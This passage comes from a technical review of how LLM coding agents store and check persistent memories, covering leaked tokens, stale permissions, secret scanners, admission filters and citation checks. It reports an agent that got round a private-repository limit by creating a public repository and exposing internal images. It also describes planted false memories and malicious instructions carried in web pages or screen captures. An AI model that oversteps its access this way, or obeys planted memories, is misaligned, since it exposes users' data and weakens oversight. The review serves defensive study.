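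As the history grew, the rate on the generated data rose to 30–50% for memory systems that search widely through old entries. It stayed roughly flat, often at 10–20%, for a system that kept only the most recent messages. Shuffling the messages changed some results but didn't remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

Rates in everyday use should be much lower than these, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble in a trial run and the model judging the answers was too strict. A person who checked the 161 errors it had attributed to memory confirmed only 81. The judge's mistakes didn't seem to depend on the length of the history, so the upward trend is more credible than the rates themselves. The rates also include cases in which the assistant gave one person's details to another, so only part of each figure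 concerns outdated information.

### Crowding out useful memories

The third harm is that old entries can crowd out useful ones, even when they contain no secrets and grant no dangerous permissions. For example, a week of debugging might leave a dozen entries about failures on the staging server, while the memory software fetches only five entries for each task. When the developer asks why the billing service is reading the wrong configuration on staging, the five closest matches all describe old failures, and the entry that gives the configuration's location comes sixth. The agent doesn't receive that entry, so it searches the code repository, which doesn't contain the configuration.

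jamebobob's audit of a personal agent showed that memory stores can fill up with useless entries, but it didn't count the tasks that went wrong because of them. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) measured the effect on tasks and found much less cause for concern. In the experiment, an agent running GPT-5-mini carried out simulated household tasks through text in ALFWorld. After each task, the software saved a summary of what the agent had done and whether it had worked. Before each new task, the software fetched the five closest summaries.

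Over 100 tasks, an agent with unlimited memory solved 97.5 on average across two runs, against 86 for an agent with no memory. Over 200 tasks, the scores were 192 and 182. Limiting the memory to 50 entries made little difference, whichever rule was used to discard entries, whereas it should have raised the scores if useless entries had been doing harm. Reddy concludes that pollution doesn't arise naturally in these tasks over runs of this length.

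Reddy deliberately added false entries to an agent's memory. After every real entry, the software saved three invented failures with the same task description, so three-quarters of the store was noise. The share of fetched entries that were useful fell from 20.2% to 12.4% for the unlimited store, and from 15.8% to 3.8% for a store that discarded its oldest entries first. The false entries caused trouble because they closely resembled the task at hand. The entries fetched from the unlimited store were, on average, the most similar to the query, but few of them helped.

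Reddy's own method, TraceRetain, scores entries on features such as their age, whether the attempt succeeded and how often the agent has used them, and discards the lowest-scoring ones. The better of its two main versions went only from 16.9% to 16.6% under the noise. The test suited TraceRetain because the invented entries were repetitive failures, and its scoring penalises both repetition and failure. Even with the invented entries, the unlimited store led to 95 solved tasks out of 100, compared with 88 for no memory.

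This is good evidence that crowding can be a minor problem for a capable model, at least over a few hundred tasks, though jamebobob's store was much larger than any of these. The result also has little bearing on the other two harms. Nothing in ALFWorld expires or applies only in a sandbox, and an agent can solve nearly every task while its store contains a working password. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that harmless notes made credential exposure more likely, while Reddy found that harmless entries didn't reduce success. These findings are compatible because an agent that prints a password may still complete the health check.

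### Remembering too little

An agent that saved nothing would avoid all three harms but work less well. Reddy let agents build up memory on 100 tasks, then gave them 50 new ones. Agents with memory solved 47 to 49 of the new tasks and needed 10 to 12 steps per task, while an agent without memory solved 39 and needed about 21.

Forgetting can be a security problem too. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that exposed production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system by repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. During a routine code review, the assistant read all of the computer's environment variables when it couldn't find its configuration file. Udinmwen blames a lack of institutional memory. Without memory, a warning given in one session doesn't carry over to the next. A lasting note to read only the necessary settings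 might have prevented the later leaks.

That reading is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. TechRadar published the article and tagged it with a product from the security vendor NordLayer, so the account may come from a company that sells protection against such leaks. The article also says that agents ignore past warnings. If the assistant had access to those warnings and ignored them, another note might not have helped.

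### Documented incidents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced a break-in, outage or other loss to a debugging credential in an agent's memory. The closest case is Claude Code, which saved passwords from individual commands in its settings files during ordinary work. Developers then published those files. But Apiiro didn't establish that the passwords worked, and Lakera counted exposed credentials, not break-ins.

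Glow's *PixelLeak* describes the nearest case to a temporary workaround becoming standing practice. The security company found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub through their coding agents. A developer would ask for screenshots of a change, and the agent couldn't display them in a private project. When Glow reproduced the problem, the agent created a new public repository to hold the images. Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026) adds that shared skill files, which are saved instructions for a particular kind of task, turned one agent's workaround into the procedure for every agent. That would be a real case of harm through saved instructions, though it involves screenshots and not a debugging credential. But Pipeline Mag's articles are AI-generated, so the claim needs better support.

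Ganesan analyses five well-known incidents from 2025 and 2026 involving agents' or developers' credentials, and traces none of them to memory. The causes include tokens with overly broad access and keys that any program on the machine could read. In one incident, malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and used the AI tools installed there to search for more secrets. That search could have found a token stored in an agent's notes.

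Ganesan chose these cases to illustrate different weaknesses, so they can't show that memory never plays a part. Memory's role would also be hard to prove, because a server's log can record that someone used a token but not where they found it.

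## First view: filter before anything is stored

Write-time filtering decides what may enter an agent's durable memory, and in what form, before the software saves it. If TOKEN-A never enters that memory, the agent can't repeat it to a colleague, and nobody has to work out later whether a leak came from the notes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fetching more entries no longer increased leaks once the software stored only key facts.

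Filtering early also takes less computation, because the software checks each entry once, however often later sessions read it. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, Zahn and Chana (2026) count nine model calls per question for a system that retrieves eight passages and checks them at reading time, eight to judge the passages and one to answer. If the system filters entries before storing them, each question takes one call. A check at reading time also covers only the entries that the search returns. If a dozen notes about staging failures push the configuration's location out of the top five results, checking those five notes can't bring it back.

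The argument for early filtering most relevant to temporary context is that words like "until midnight" and "because this is a sandbox" are usually still in the agent's context window while it writes its notes. A later session may have only a note without them. But this helps only if the filter receives those words. A filter that gets only "The user wants confirmations skipped" has no more information than a later reader would. Existing filters differ a good deal in how much of the conversation they examine.

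### Telling the model what to leave out

The simplest filter, and the one Claude Code relies on, is an instruction to the model that writes the notes. Anthropic used to encourage people to save notes themselves with a keyboard shortcut, but Claude now saves relevant memories automatically, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. The instructions therefore have to replace some of the judgment that users once applied.

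Anthropic's documentation defines the four kinds of note that the model may keep:

- `user` notes cover the person's role, expertise and working preferences.
- `feedback` notes cover corrections the person makes and approaches they confirm.
- `project` notes cover ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and its history don't reveal.
- `reference` notes record where to find information outside the project.

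The model skips anything CLAUDE.md already covers, as well as file paths and debugging fixes, which count as things it can work out from the code. For other information, the criterion is whether it would be useful in a future conversation, and some sessions produce no notes. BestHub's *What to Store and When to Skip*, a third-party article, reproduces an exclusion list from Claude Code that also rules out work in progress and "temporary state". According to that list, the exclusions apply even when the user explicitly asks the agent to save something.

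In the billing example, the configuration's location fits `reference`. TOKEN-A counts as temporary state, so the model should leave the token out even if the developer says "remember the staging token". The permission, "skip the confirmations", is harder to classify. It corrects how the agent works, and `feedback` notes record corrections, but the model has to recognize that "because this is a sandbox" makes this correction temporary state. The `project` category is also hard to apply, because it covers ongoing work and deadlines while the exclusion list rules out work in progress. A message that staging is down until three o'clock could reasonably be stored or left out.

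A model can also fail to follow its instructions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says this about instructions written by users. To block an action whatever the model decides, it recommends a hook, which is a script that runs automatically at a fixed point. A team could presumably use a hook to inspect notes before Claude saves them, though a script would detect a token much more easily than a permission recorded without its condition.

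Evidence on how well the exclusion rules work is anecdotal. *Claude Code Memory*, a set of notes on the feature, describes a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News in which one commenter deletes about 95% of the automatic memories because they matter only for the task at hand. Another runs a clean-up routine that usually ends in deletion. Two commenters are too few to establish a typical rate, and people with tidy memory folders have less reason to post. Still, the memories the first commenter deletes are the kind that the rules are supposed to exclude.

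When a bad note gets through, the design of the store affects how far it spreads. Claude Code keeps automatic memories on the developer's machine, so TOKEN-A wouldn't reach colleagues unless someone copied the files. But all working copies of a repository on that machine share one memory folder, so if the agent records a logging convention from an experimental branch, it can load the same note while working on the main code. The software prompts the model to merge or drop stale entries when the index file approaches its size limit, so a short index with one expired token wouldn't trigger this clean-up.

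### Waiting until the work is over

Codex separates note-taking from the conversation itself. Its memory feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, the software works through four steps, which OpenAI sets out in the documentation for the code:

1. When the user starts a new session, the software looks for earlier conversations that have been idle long enough. The default wait is six hours, and users can set it anywhere from one hour to 48, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.
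2. A model reads the relevant parts of each conversation and writes a detailed memory and a short summary. It may also return nothing, and the software counts that as a successful run.
3. The software redacts secrets, replacing any it detects in the model's output with a placeholder, and stores the result in a database.
4. A second agent, which has no network access, consolidates the results into the files that later sessions load.

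Besides avoiding half-finished work, the delay gives some temporary facts time to expire. If the developer stops at 5 p.m., the conversation isn't eligible until 11 p.m., and extraction won't run until someone opens a new session, probably the next morning. TOKEN-A will have expired at midnight, so a model given the current date could leave it out. The delay doesn't help in this way with the permission, because the date and time don't show when the agent left the sandbox.

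*Memory Writing Agent*, which a Codex user posted online, is a copy of the consolidation instructions that OpenAI gave the second agent in about April 2026. The agent must never store tokens, keys or passwords, and it should not promote "one-off impressions, or assistant proposals" to lasting memory. If it finds nothing worth saving, it should leave the files unchanged. It must state in every block of notes which working directory the block applies to and when it is safe to reuse. It should also record preferences in close to the user's own words, along with the situation in which the user expressed them.

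These are sensible responses to the errors measured by Panthi and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues. A note saying "when debugging in the sandbox, the user asked to skip confirmations" is far safer than "the user wants confirmations skipped". However, the instructions forbid the consolidating agent from opening the original transcripts, so it can't recover a condition that the first model dropped. The software also ranks memories for consolidation by how often the agent has used them. Frequent use is a reasonable sign that a memory is useful, but a permission that comes up in every deployment would rank highly even if it no longer applied.

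Users can set Codex to leave whole conversations out of memory if they used outside material, such as web searches or external tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. This setting is off by default. It would block many of the ways that something the agent merely read could become a memory, including planted posts like those in the OpenClaw experiment. But it is blunt, since one web search during the billing session would prevent the agent from remembering the configuration's location. It also wouldn't keep TOKEN-A out of memory if the developer pasted it into a conversation that used no outside tools.

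Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI Memory Internals* that redaction applies only to the extracted memory, so the raw session files may still contain whatever the developer typed. Vaughan inferred parts of this account from the software's behaviour, but it agrees with OpenAI's description of the pipeline. OpenAI tells users not to store secrets in memories and to review the files before sharing them.

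An optional Codex feature builds memories from captures of the user's screen, so the filter has to handle a wider range of material. OpenAI's *Chronicle* warns that malicious instructions on a web page could influence the agent this way. It also seems possible for a capture to include TOKEN-A by accident, if the developer looks it up in a password manager without pasting it anywhere.

### Finding secrets in text

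A scanner can look for a secret's format or for the randomness of its characters. Fluree Labs' *Secrets and sensitivity*, the documentation for a memory tool that can save notes in a project's repository, describes checking the format. Before storing a note, the tool looks for known formats, such as GitHub tokens beginning with `ghp_`, text following `password=`, and database addresses that contain a username and password. It replaces each match with `[REDACTED]` and prints a warning. It stores the rest of the note, so a later session can still learn that a key is in the team's password manager.

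A randomness check needs no list of formats. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which shows how unpredictable a string's characters are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string made up of character $i$, and the result is in bits per character. The word "sunshine" scores 2.5, because it has six different letters and two of them appear twice. A string of 32 different characters scores 5. pkg.go.dev's *redact* (2026), the documentation for a redaction package, sets the threshold at 4.5.

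These invented examples show where the two methods differ:

| Text | Fluree's listed patterns | Entropy threshold of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| `password=sunshine` | Catch it | Misses it |
| "The staging key is q7Zt0LmX4vRb9KcWn2HyEu6PsJdA8fGo" | Miss it | Catches it |
| "The staging password is sunshine" | Miss it | Misses it |

The last row matters for agent memory because a model summarising a session may turn text like the first row, such as `password=sunshine` in a configuration file, into an ordinary sentence. If the software scans only the summary, the punctuation that would have revealed the password is gone. Codex redacts after extraction, so it may have this weakness, though Vaughan notes that its exact detection rules are undocumented. Scanning both the conversation before the model reads it and the model's output would catch more.

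The check can't catch a secret shorter than 23 characters, because a string needs at least 23 different characters to reach the 4.5-bit threshold. The sample token from Chen and colleagues' study, XQ7-VIOLET-3829, scores about 3.8. The check also can't catch a hexadecimal key of any length, because hexadecimal has only 16 symbols and therefore a maximum of 4 bits. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these secrets but would also flag more harmless text.

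The redact package combines both methods, redacting a string if it matches one of more than 180 known formats or if the entropy check flags it. This can cause false alarms. According to its documentation, running the entropy check on raw text would corrupt harmless identifiers that look random, so the package reads structured data field by field and skips the ID fields. The scanner described in pkg.go.dev's *secrets* (2026) instead matches only distinctive formats, to avoid false alarms on ordinary output. It also works earlier, scanning the text a command prints before that text returns to the model.

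Missing a working password can be more serious than accidentally redacting a document's ID, so the stricter combination seems the better default for memory. If it still misses one, the repair takes work. Fluree's tool commits shared notes to the project's version history, so deleting a note leaves the earlier version there. Fluree Labs tells users to remove the entry, scrub the history and replace the credential.

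No scanner of this kind recognises a permission. Applied to the saved deployment command, successful redaction gives:

```
billing-deploy --target staging --token [REDACTED] --yes
```

The secret is gone, but the instruction to skip confirmations remains.

### Scoring the source

Zahn and Chana propose a more general filter that gives each incoming item a score. They call the item a knowledge object, $K$, which can be anything from a single fact to a section of a document:

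$$S(K) = w_1\,s_{\text{rep}}(K) + w_2\,s_{\text{nov}}(K) + w_3\,s_{\text{src}}(K)$$

The reputation term $s_{\text{rep}}$ reflects the contributor's trustworthiness, based on past accuracy, affiliation and verification. Novelty, $s_{\text{nov}}$, is 1 minus the embedding similarity between the item and the closest entry already in the store. The reliability term $s_{\text{src}}$ places the source in a quality tier based on signs such as peer review or independent confirmation. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each term counts, and Zahn and Chana gave reputation the most weight.

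If the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the item enters the active store, which is used for later searches. Otherwise the software puts it in an archive. Zahn and Chana suggest starting with a threshold of at least 0.6 and lowering it if the store is too sparse. The score uses only information available when the item arrives, so filtering doesn't require knowing whether a statement is true.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for reputation, 0.2 for novelty and 0.3 for reliability, with a threshold of 0.6. All the weights and scores in this table are invented:

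| Item | Reputation | Novelty | Reliability | $S(K)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staging token is TOKEN-A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 | Active store |
| Skip confirmations | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.77 | Active store |
| The configuration is in the operations team's repository | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.83 | Active store |
| An anonymous forum post says the configuration is in the code | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.28 | Archive |

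The gate keeps out the forum post, as intended. But it admits TOKEN-A, which comes from a trusted developer and is unlike anything in the store. It also admits the permission, with a lower novelty score because the store already has a rule about confirmations. Neither trust nor novelty measures how long an item will remain valid. Raising the threshold to 0.84 would archive the configuration's location and still keep the token.

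Scoring for novelty can also favour an expired credential over its replacement. Suppose the developer issues TOKEN-B the following week. The sentence "The staging token is TOKEN-B" closely resembles an existing entry, so its novelty might be only 0.05, lowering its score to 0.70. With a threshold of 0.75, the filter would archive the working token and keep the expired one in the active store.

The numbers are made up, but the problem doesn't depend on them, because all three statements come from the same developer on the same afternoon. Zahn and Chana's gate performed well in tests where the false statements came mostly from less trusted sources, but its accuracy fell when Zahn and Chana added errors to the trusted sources. The TOKEN-A statement is different because it is correct and comes from a trusted source, but stops being useful at midnight.

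The design offers some protection when a temporary instruction overwrites a standing rule. When a new item updates an old one, the software moves the old version to the archive and links the two, instead of deleting it as Mem0's original design could. If "skip confirmations" replaces the standing rule, an investigator can follow the link and restore the rule, but until someone does, the agent will retrieve only the exception.

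### Predicting whether a memory will be useful

An admission controller is a filter that decides whether each candidate memory deserves a place in the store. In *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe one called A-MAC, which comes closer to measuring a memory's lifetime. It scores a candidate $m$ on five features, each between 0 and 1:

$$S(m) = w_1U(m) + w_2C(m) + w_3N(m) + w_4R(m) + w_5T(m)$$

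$U$ is future utility. A language model estimates it by judging whether the information is actionable, supports likely follow-up questions, or expresses a persistent preference or constraint. $C$ is confidence, measured by how closely the candidate's wording matches something in the conversation, which penalises invented details. $N$ is novelty, calculated much as in Zahn and Chana's gate. $R$ is recency, which halves about every 69 hours after someone mentions the information. $T$ is a type score, which simple language rules set high for stable information such as preferences and low for passing states. The researchers chose the weights and the admission threshold by testing combinations on conversations with known answers.

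Several of these features would favor admitting TOKEN-A. The developer did say it, so confidence is high. Recency measures how long ago someone mentioned the token, so six hours later it would still be 0.94, whether the token lasts a day or a year. Only utility and type could count against the token. In the researchers' tests, type mattered most. Removing it lowered A-MAC's F1, a combined measure of how many useful memories it admits and how few useless ones, from 0.583 to 0.476. Removing any other feature lowered F1 by at most 0.028.

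That result supports filtering on lifetime, even in a rough form. But the tests used LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, and the researchers had in mind passing states such as temporary emotions. Rules that recognise preferences from their wording could easily give "I want confirmations skipped" a high score. A-MAC also did worse on professional conversations than on personal ones, with F1 scores of 0.338 and 0.482. Those figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports 0.583 for the whole test set, and the combined score should fall between the two if the researchers calculated F1 in the usual way.

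A-MAC can let temporary information overwrite a lasting memory. If a new candidate closely resembles an existing memory but differs in content, the software merges the two when the new one scores higher. An exception from this afternoon could outscore a standing rule from three weeks ago partly because it is newer.

### What the writer can't foresee

The main objection to filtering early is that nobody knows at the time of writing what later tasks will need. A-MAC's own results show how difficult the prediction is. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used to choose the threshold, about 36 of every 100 candidates were worth keeping. The precision and recall they report imply these counts:

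| Threshold | Useful memories admitted, of 36 | Useless memories admitted, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 36 | 64 |
| 0.55 | 34 | 49 |
| 0.65 | 21 | 36 |
| 0.70 | 16 | 26 |

At the best setting, 0.55, the filter kept out 15 useless memories and lost two useful ones. That is a fair trade, but most of the useless memories still got through. At a stricter setting of 0.65, the filter lost 15 of the 36 useful memories, and a slightly larger share of what remained was useless. Better models will probably judge usefulness better than Qwen 2.5, which scored utility here, but some later needs depend on events that haven't happened when the filter runs.

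Claude Code and Codex treat debugging fixes, a common case, differently. Claude Code's rules exclude them because the model can find them in the code. Codex's consolidation instructions tell the model to record the symptom, its cause and the fix that worked. Both positions are defensible. The final fix is already in the billing service's code, so a note would duplicate it, but the code doesn't show the two failed attempts or the error message that pointed to the cause. Those details are worth keeping only if the bug comes back.

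Zahn and Chana reply that a filter can archive the items it rejects instead of deleting them. An archived item can return to the active store if circumstances change, and someone can check the archive to see what the filter rejected. They argue that wrongly rejecting an item is therefore less serious than wrongly admitting one, because the admitted item keeps interfering with searches.

This works well when someone knows that something is missing. If the bug returns in March and the developer remembers the earlier investigation, they can ask the agent to search the archive. An agent working alone may have no reason to look, because nothing in its active memory indicates that an archived note exists. The software could search the archive whenever an ordinary lookup fails, but then it would have to judge old, rejected entries at reading time, and filtering early would save much less.

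Archiving doesn't protect secrets, because a token in an archive is still readable on the disk and may stay there longer than it would in an active store that people regularly clean. Secrets therefore have to be redacted before the software scores an item or chooses where to put it. The worry that the agent might need a discarded item later is also weakest for secrets, because the developer can issue a new token if the agent needs access to staging again.

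## Second view: store broadly and check before use

With read-time filtering, the agent saves whatever might be useful. When a later session retrieves an entry, the agent or its software decides whether to use, check or ignore it.

The best argument for waiting to check a memory is that its truth often depends on what happens after the agent writes it. When an agent sees a new logging convention in an experimental branch, nobody knows yet whether the team will merge it. A week later, the agent can find out by opening a file. Even on the same day, the convention can be right for an agent working in the branch and wrong for one working on the main code.

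Whether a stored note is useful also depends on the question. If the operations team moves the configuration in March, the note from December will mislead someone deploying the service, but it will help someone investigating why a deployment failed in January. *PACMI* (2026), a method for tracking outdated memories, keeps replaced records for this reason.

Checking a claim is usually easier than deciding in advance what will matter. GitHub built the memory of its Copilot agents around this difference, describing the problem as "hard to solve, but easy to verify". An agent might read much of a codebase before it discovers that three files must carry the same version number. Once it has noted where they are, it can confirm the note with three quick reads. GitHub also considered a separate service that would merge duplicates, track the state of branches and delete outdated entries. It decided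 against this because of the cost, and because agents would still have to reconcile their memories with the code when they read them.

### How Copilot checks a stored fact

Copilot's agents save a memory by calling a tool when they find something likely to affect later work. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a proposed change sees that a developer has updated the same version number in three places. The agent saves the fact that the number must match in the client library, the server and the documentation. It also records that a mismatch can break the integration, and adds three citations, each giving a file and a line.

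A later session handles the memory like this:

1. The software puts the repository's most recent memories into the prompt.
2. Before applying one, the model reads the cited lines in the current branch, as its instructions require.
3. If the code contradicts the memory, or a cited line doesn't exist, the instructions encourage the model to save a corrected version.
4. If the citations hold up and the memory is useful, the instructions encourage the model to save it again, which renews its date.

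Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and GitHub says the timer may restart when an agent validates and uses an entry. In its March 2026 announcement, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, GitHub promises that stale context is "never used". That promise is too strong, because the check relies on the model following an instruction in its prompt.

The check works as GitHub intended for the logging convention. An agent on the main code opens the cited line, finds the old format and ignores the memory. But the agent might also save the old format as a correction, and that correction would contradict the code the next agent sees in the experimental branch. The record in GitHub's example has no field for the branch, so agents on the two branches could keep correcting each other until the team merges or abandons the experiment. This would waste effort but shouldn't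 cause errors, as long as each agent checks its own branch.

A citation can also support only part of a memory. The agent inferred from one developer's change that three version numbers have to match, but checking the citations confirms only that they match today.

### GitHub's evaluation

GitHub planted false memories in test repositories. The memories contradicted the code, and their citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that in every test case the agents checked the citations, noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory, but it doesn't say how many cases there were. These false memories were also easy to catch, because the evidence against them was where the agents had been told to look.

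A second test used memories that agents had written during earlier tasks, deliberately including a large share from branches that developers had abandoned or closed without merging. With these memories, Copilot's code review gained 3% in precision (how many of its comments were right) and 4% in recall (how many of the real problems it found). This result is more informative about temporary context than the first, because the memories improved reviews even though many came from abandoned work.

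GitHub then ran A/B tests, in which some developers' agents had memory and others' did not:

| Agent | Measure | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Pull requests (proposed changes) that developers merged | 90% | 83% |
| Code review | Positive feedback on comments | 77% | 75% |

GitHub was testing its own product, though the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The A/B tests measure only whether memory is useful, so they can miss pollution. For example, a developer could merge a good change from an agent whose store also held an expired password. GitHub also didn't report results for a version with memory but no citation check, so the figures don't show how much of the benefit came from checking.

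### A fact, a permission and a token

In the billing example, this design works well for remembering the configuration's location. The configuration is in another repository, but the billing code probably has a deployment script that fetches it, and the memory can cite the line that does so. If the operations team moves the configuration in March and someone edits the script, the next agent to check the citation will see the change.

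The check fails if the cited line stays the same while something it depends on changes. The script might fetch the configuration from `$CONFIG_REPO`, a name defined in another file. If someone changed that definition, the cited line would still look as it did in December. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) follows such names to the underlying value and stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes when the content does. A missing citation is still dangerous, because the uncited value can change without any signal.

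Their experiment is independent evidence for tying memories to code. They generated seven software projects, each with 96 behaviours that an earlier session had verified, and then delivered an update that changed some values and withheld others. An agent had to decide which earlier verifications still held. In all seven projects, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with hashed records than with ordinary notes or no notes. Claude Sonnet 5 scored perfectly with the hashed records but often did so without them, so the method may matter less as models improve.

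Checking only whether a file had changed would have been too coarse, casting doubt on about 88 of the 96 behaviours when the update affected only about 17. Hsu and colleagues also let the agent answer "unprovable" when the new content wasn't available, because it would otherwise have had to guess between valid and invalid.

The permission to skip confirmations has no line of code to cite, so Copilot would probably treat it as a user preference, a type of memory that GitHub added in May 2026. These entries may cite the user's own words, and GitHub leaves Copilot to use its "best judgment" about whether a preference still applies. The model can check this if the quotation includes "this is a sandbox", but not if it includes only "skip the confirmations".

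Preferences also apply more widely than facts, which stay in their repository. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026), Copilot can infer a preference from behaviour and apply it in every repository the user works in. The permission from the billing sandbox could therefore reach an agent working on an unrelated live system, and only the model's judgment would prevent the agent from acting on it. GitHub seems to have been thinking of preferences such as commit style and tone, where a wrong guess does little harm.

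The developer has one chance to notice, when Copilot asks for approval to store the memory. Since late May, that prompt has shown whether the entry will be a personal preference or a repository fact (GitHub, *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). Turning memory off for the billing repository would not remove the stored permission, because that setting doesn't affect preferences.

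For TOKEN-A, any check at reading time comes too late. If an agent had saved the token as a repository fact, all the repository's contributors could see it. Copilot also loads recent memories into the prompt before the model checks any of them, so the token would be in the context window even if the model then decided not to use it. If asked to forget the token, Copilot down-votes the memory where voting is available and shows the user where to delete it, but the user still has to delete it.

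### Whether agents bother to check

GitHub found that the check added no significant delay, but an agent with hundreds of memories from many sources can't verify them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which memories models choose to check. An agent inherited six one-line memories about a business, each linked to a source record, and could open two records before making a decision. One memory was a warning that a discount had driven customers away and that nobody should use it again. A newer record withdrew the ban, and an agent that opened the memory's source would see that record too.

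The agents opened that source in about one in five episodes. When the ban was out of date, they still followed it in 116 of 150 episodes. Nakayashiki then reserved one of the two checks for the memory in question, and the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models readily changed their decisions once they saw the evidence, but they rarely looked for it, apparently because the memory seemed settled.

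Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made no clear difference. In a related test, adding one sentence that told the agent to prioritize checking memories that state a limit on a possible action raised the score from 16 out of 150 to 150. Letting agents open more records also helped, and those that could open four of the six chose the right one 89% of the time.

The scenario had only six memories, and the outdated one happened to restrict the most tempting action. A memory like "Skip the confirmations" removes a limit instead, and Nakayashiki's added sentence could steer an agent away from checking it. A team that adapted the rule for permissions would have to reword and retest it.

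### Mem0 moves the work to reading

Mem0 originally tried to resolve contradictions when it saved new memories, by updating or deleting old entries. It stopped doing this in version 2.0.0 of its Python software, released on 14 April 2026. A single model call now extracts new facts and adds them, and "nothing is overwritten", according to Mem0's release notes, *SDK & Tools*. For applications that relied on the old updates and deletions, Mem0 says the new design "handles this at retrieval time instead".

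According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company changed its approach because reconciling facts while saving them was slow and destroyed context. Updates sometimes erased an important part of the original, and deletions removed information that later mattered. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new system keeps both locations, so it can still work out what "your old neighborhood" means.

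This fixes the worst outcome in the billing example, where "skip confirmations" could delete the standing rule. Both entries now survive, and the retrieval step has to select the right one for the model. Mem0 ranks entries by similarity of meaning, shared keywords and matching names, with some signals about time. None of these indicates that the permission applied only in a sandbox. A separate feature ranks recently accessed memories higher and idle ones lower, although Mem0 says it never deletes or hides any. As with Codex's ranking by use, a permission that the agent often recalls would stay near the top.

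The redesign also stores facts that the agent generated, with the same weight as facts from the user. This is useful when the agent has booked a flight, but less desirable when it has suggested turning off confirmations and the developer never replied. Since June, Mem0's searches have returned an `attributed_to` field, which should help an agent distinguish its own facts from the user's if it checks the field.

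In Mem0's own tests, its score on LoCoMo rose from 71.4 to 92.5, and its score on LongMemEval, another test of long-term conversational memory, rose from 67.8 to 94.4. But on BEAM, a harder benchmark, it scored only 35.7 for resolving contradictions in a million tokens of history, its lowest score among the ten categories at that size. These scores come from Mem0's paid platform, and the company expects somewhat different results from its open-source version.

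An outside test of Mem0's open-source version had less favorable results. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) gave version 2.0.11 a set of 102 invented questions, 17 of each of six kinds. Mem0 answered 16 of 17 correctly in a category that used historical evidence to ask about both the past and the present. It answered 6 of 17 correctly when a fact had been true only for a set period, and 4 of 17 when a value had changed and then changed back. A temporary permission follows that last pattern, with a rule, an exception and then the rule again. Contradiction can't be the only cause of the errors, because Mem0 also got only 6 of 17 right when nothing conflicted.

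In the months after the redesign, Mem0 gave users more control over what stays in the store. In May it added an option to delete the older memories that an entry replaced, so they don't resurface when someone deletes that entry. In June it let developers set or clear an expiry date when they update a memory. In its documentation, Mem0 suggests expiry dates or periodic clean-ups for stores that grow too large.

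### Preferring the newest entry

When a store keeps contradictory entries, the simplest way to choose between them is by date. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends preferring the newest record, trusting a user's statement over an agent's inference, and flagging contradictions. Preferring the newest record works for a change of address but gives the wrong answer for a temporary exception, because the exception is always newer than the rule it suspends.

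The alternative is to leave some conflicts between entries unresolved. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared letting the latest entry win with a set of fixed rules that could keep both conflicting entries. The rules reduced the rate of incorrect overwrites by 67.8% on one set of questions and 45.3% on another. Some of the improvement came from leaving more cases undecided. That is a good result when a permission might be out of date, because the agent can ask the developer.

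After checking a memory, the agent needs to save the result. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object and a later check settled the conflict. A system that reread the raw reports for each question detected the conflict 96.4% of the time, but after the check it gave the right location only 57.1% of the time. Recording the resolution raised this to 97.9%. Copilot's instruction to save a corrected memory serves the same purpose.

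### Screening what the search returns

Another approach puts a screening step between the search and the agent. A model or a set of rules labels each retrieved entry as current, replaced or expired, and the software drops the ones that no longer apply so they can't mislead the agent.

Vinayaka measured how accurate the labels must be for screening to help. Three models answered questions with and without screening. Each question came with about ten stored entries, some of them outdated. When every label was correct, screening raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points. Vinayaka then replaced labels with wrong ones at random. At the highest error rate, where each label had a 50% chance of being wrong, screening lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Screening made no difference to accuracy when somewhere between 67% and 76% of the labels were right, though Vinayaka warns against using those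 figures as thresholds for other models or tasks.

The benefit of screening depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how many. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and an error rate of 20%, screening still gained 18 points when its mistakes left outdated entries in. It gained about 5 points, too few to rule out chance, when its mistakes removed current entries that the question needed. In the billing example, a screener given "Ask before changing anything on a server" followed by "The user wants confirmations skipped" could easily label the first as replaced and drop the standing rule, which is the more harmful kind of error. The result would be the same as temporary overwrite, except that the rule would remain in the store, where someone could find it.

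Keeping every entry and attaching the labels as advice was not reliably safer. With GPT-4o-mini, this gained about 16 points when the labels were right and lost about 12 when many were wrong, because the model followed the labels even when they were wrong. Vinayaka suggests testing the screener on questions with known answers and turning it on only if it helps. Across the range of error rates, that policy scored 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always screening and 56.9% for never screening.

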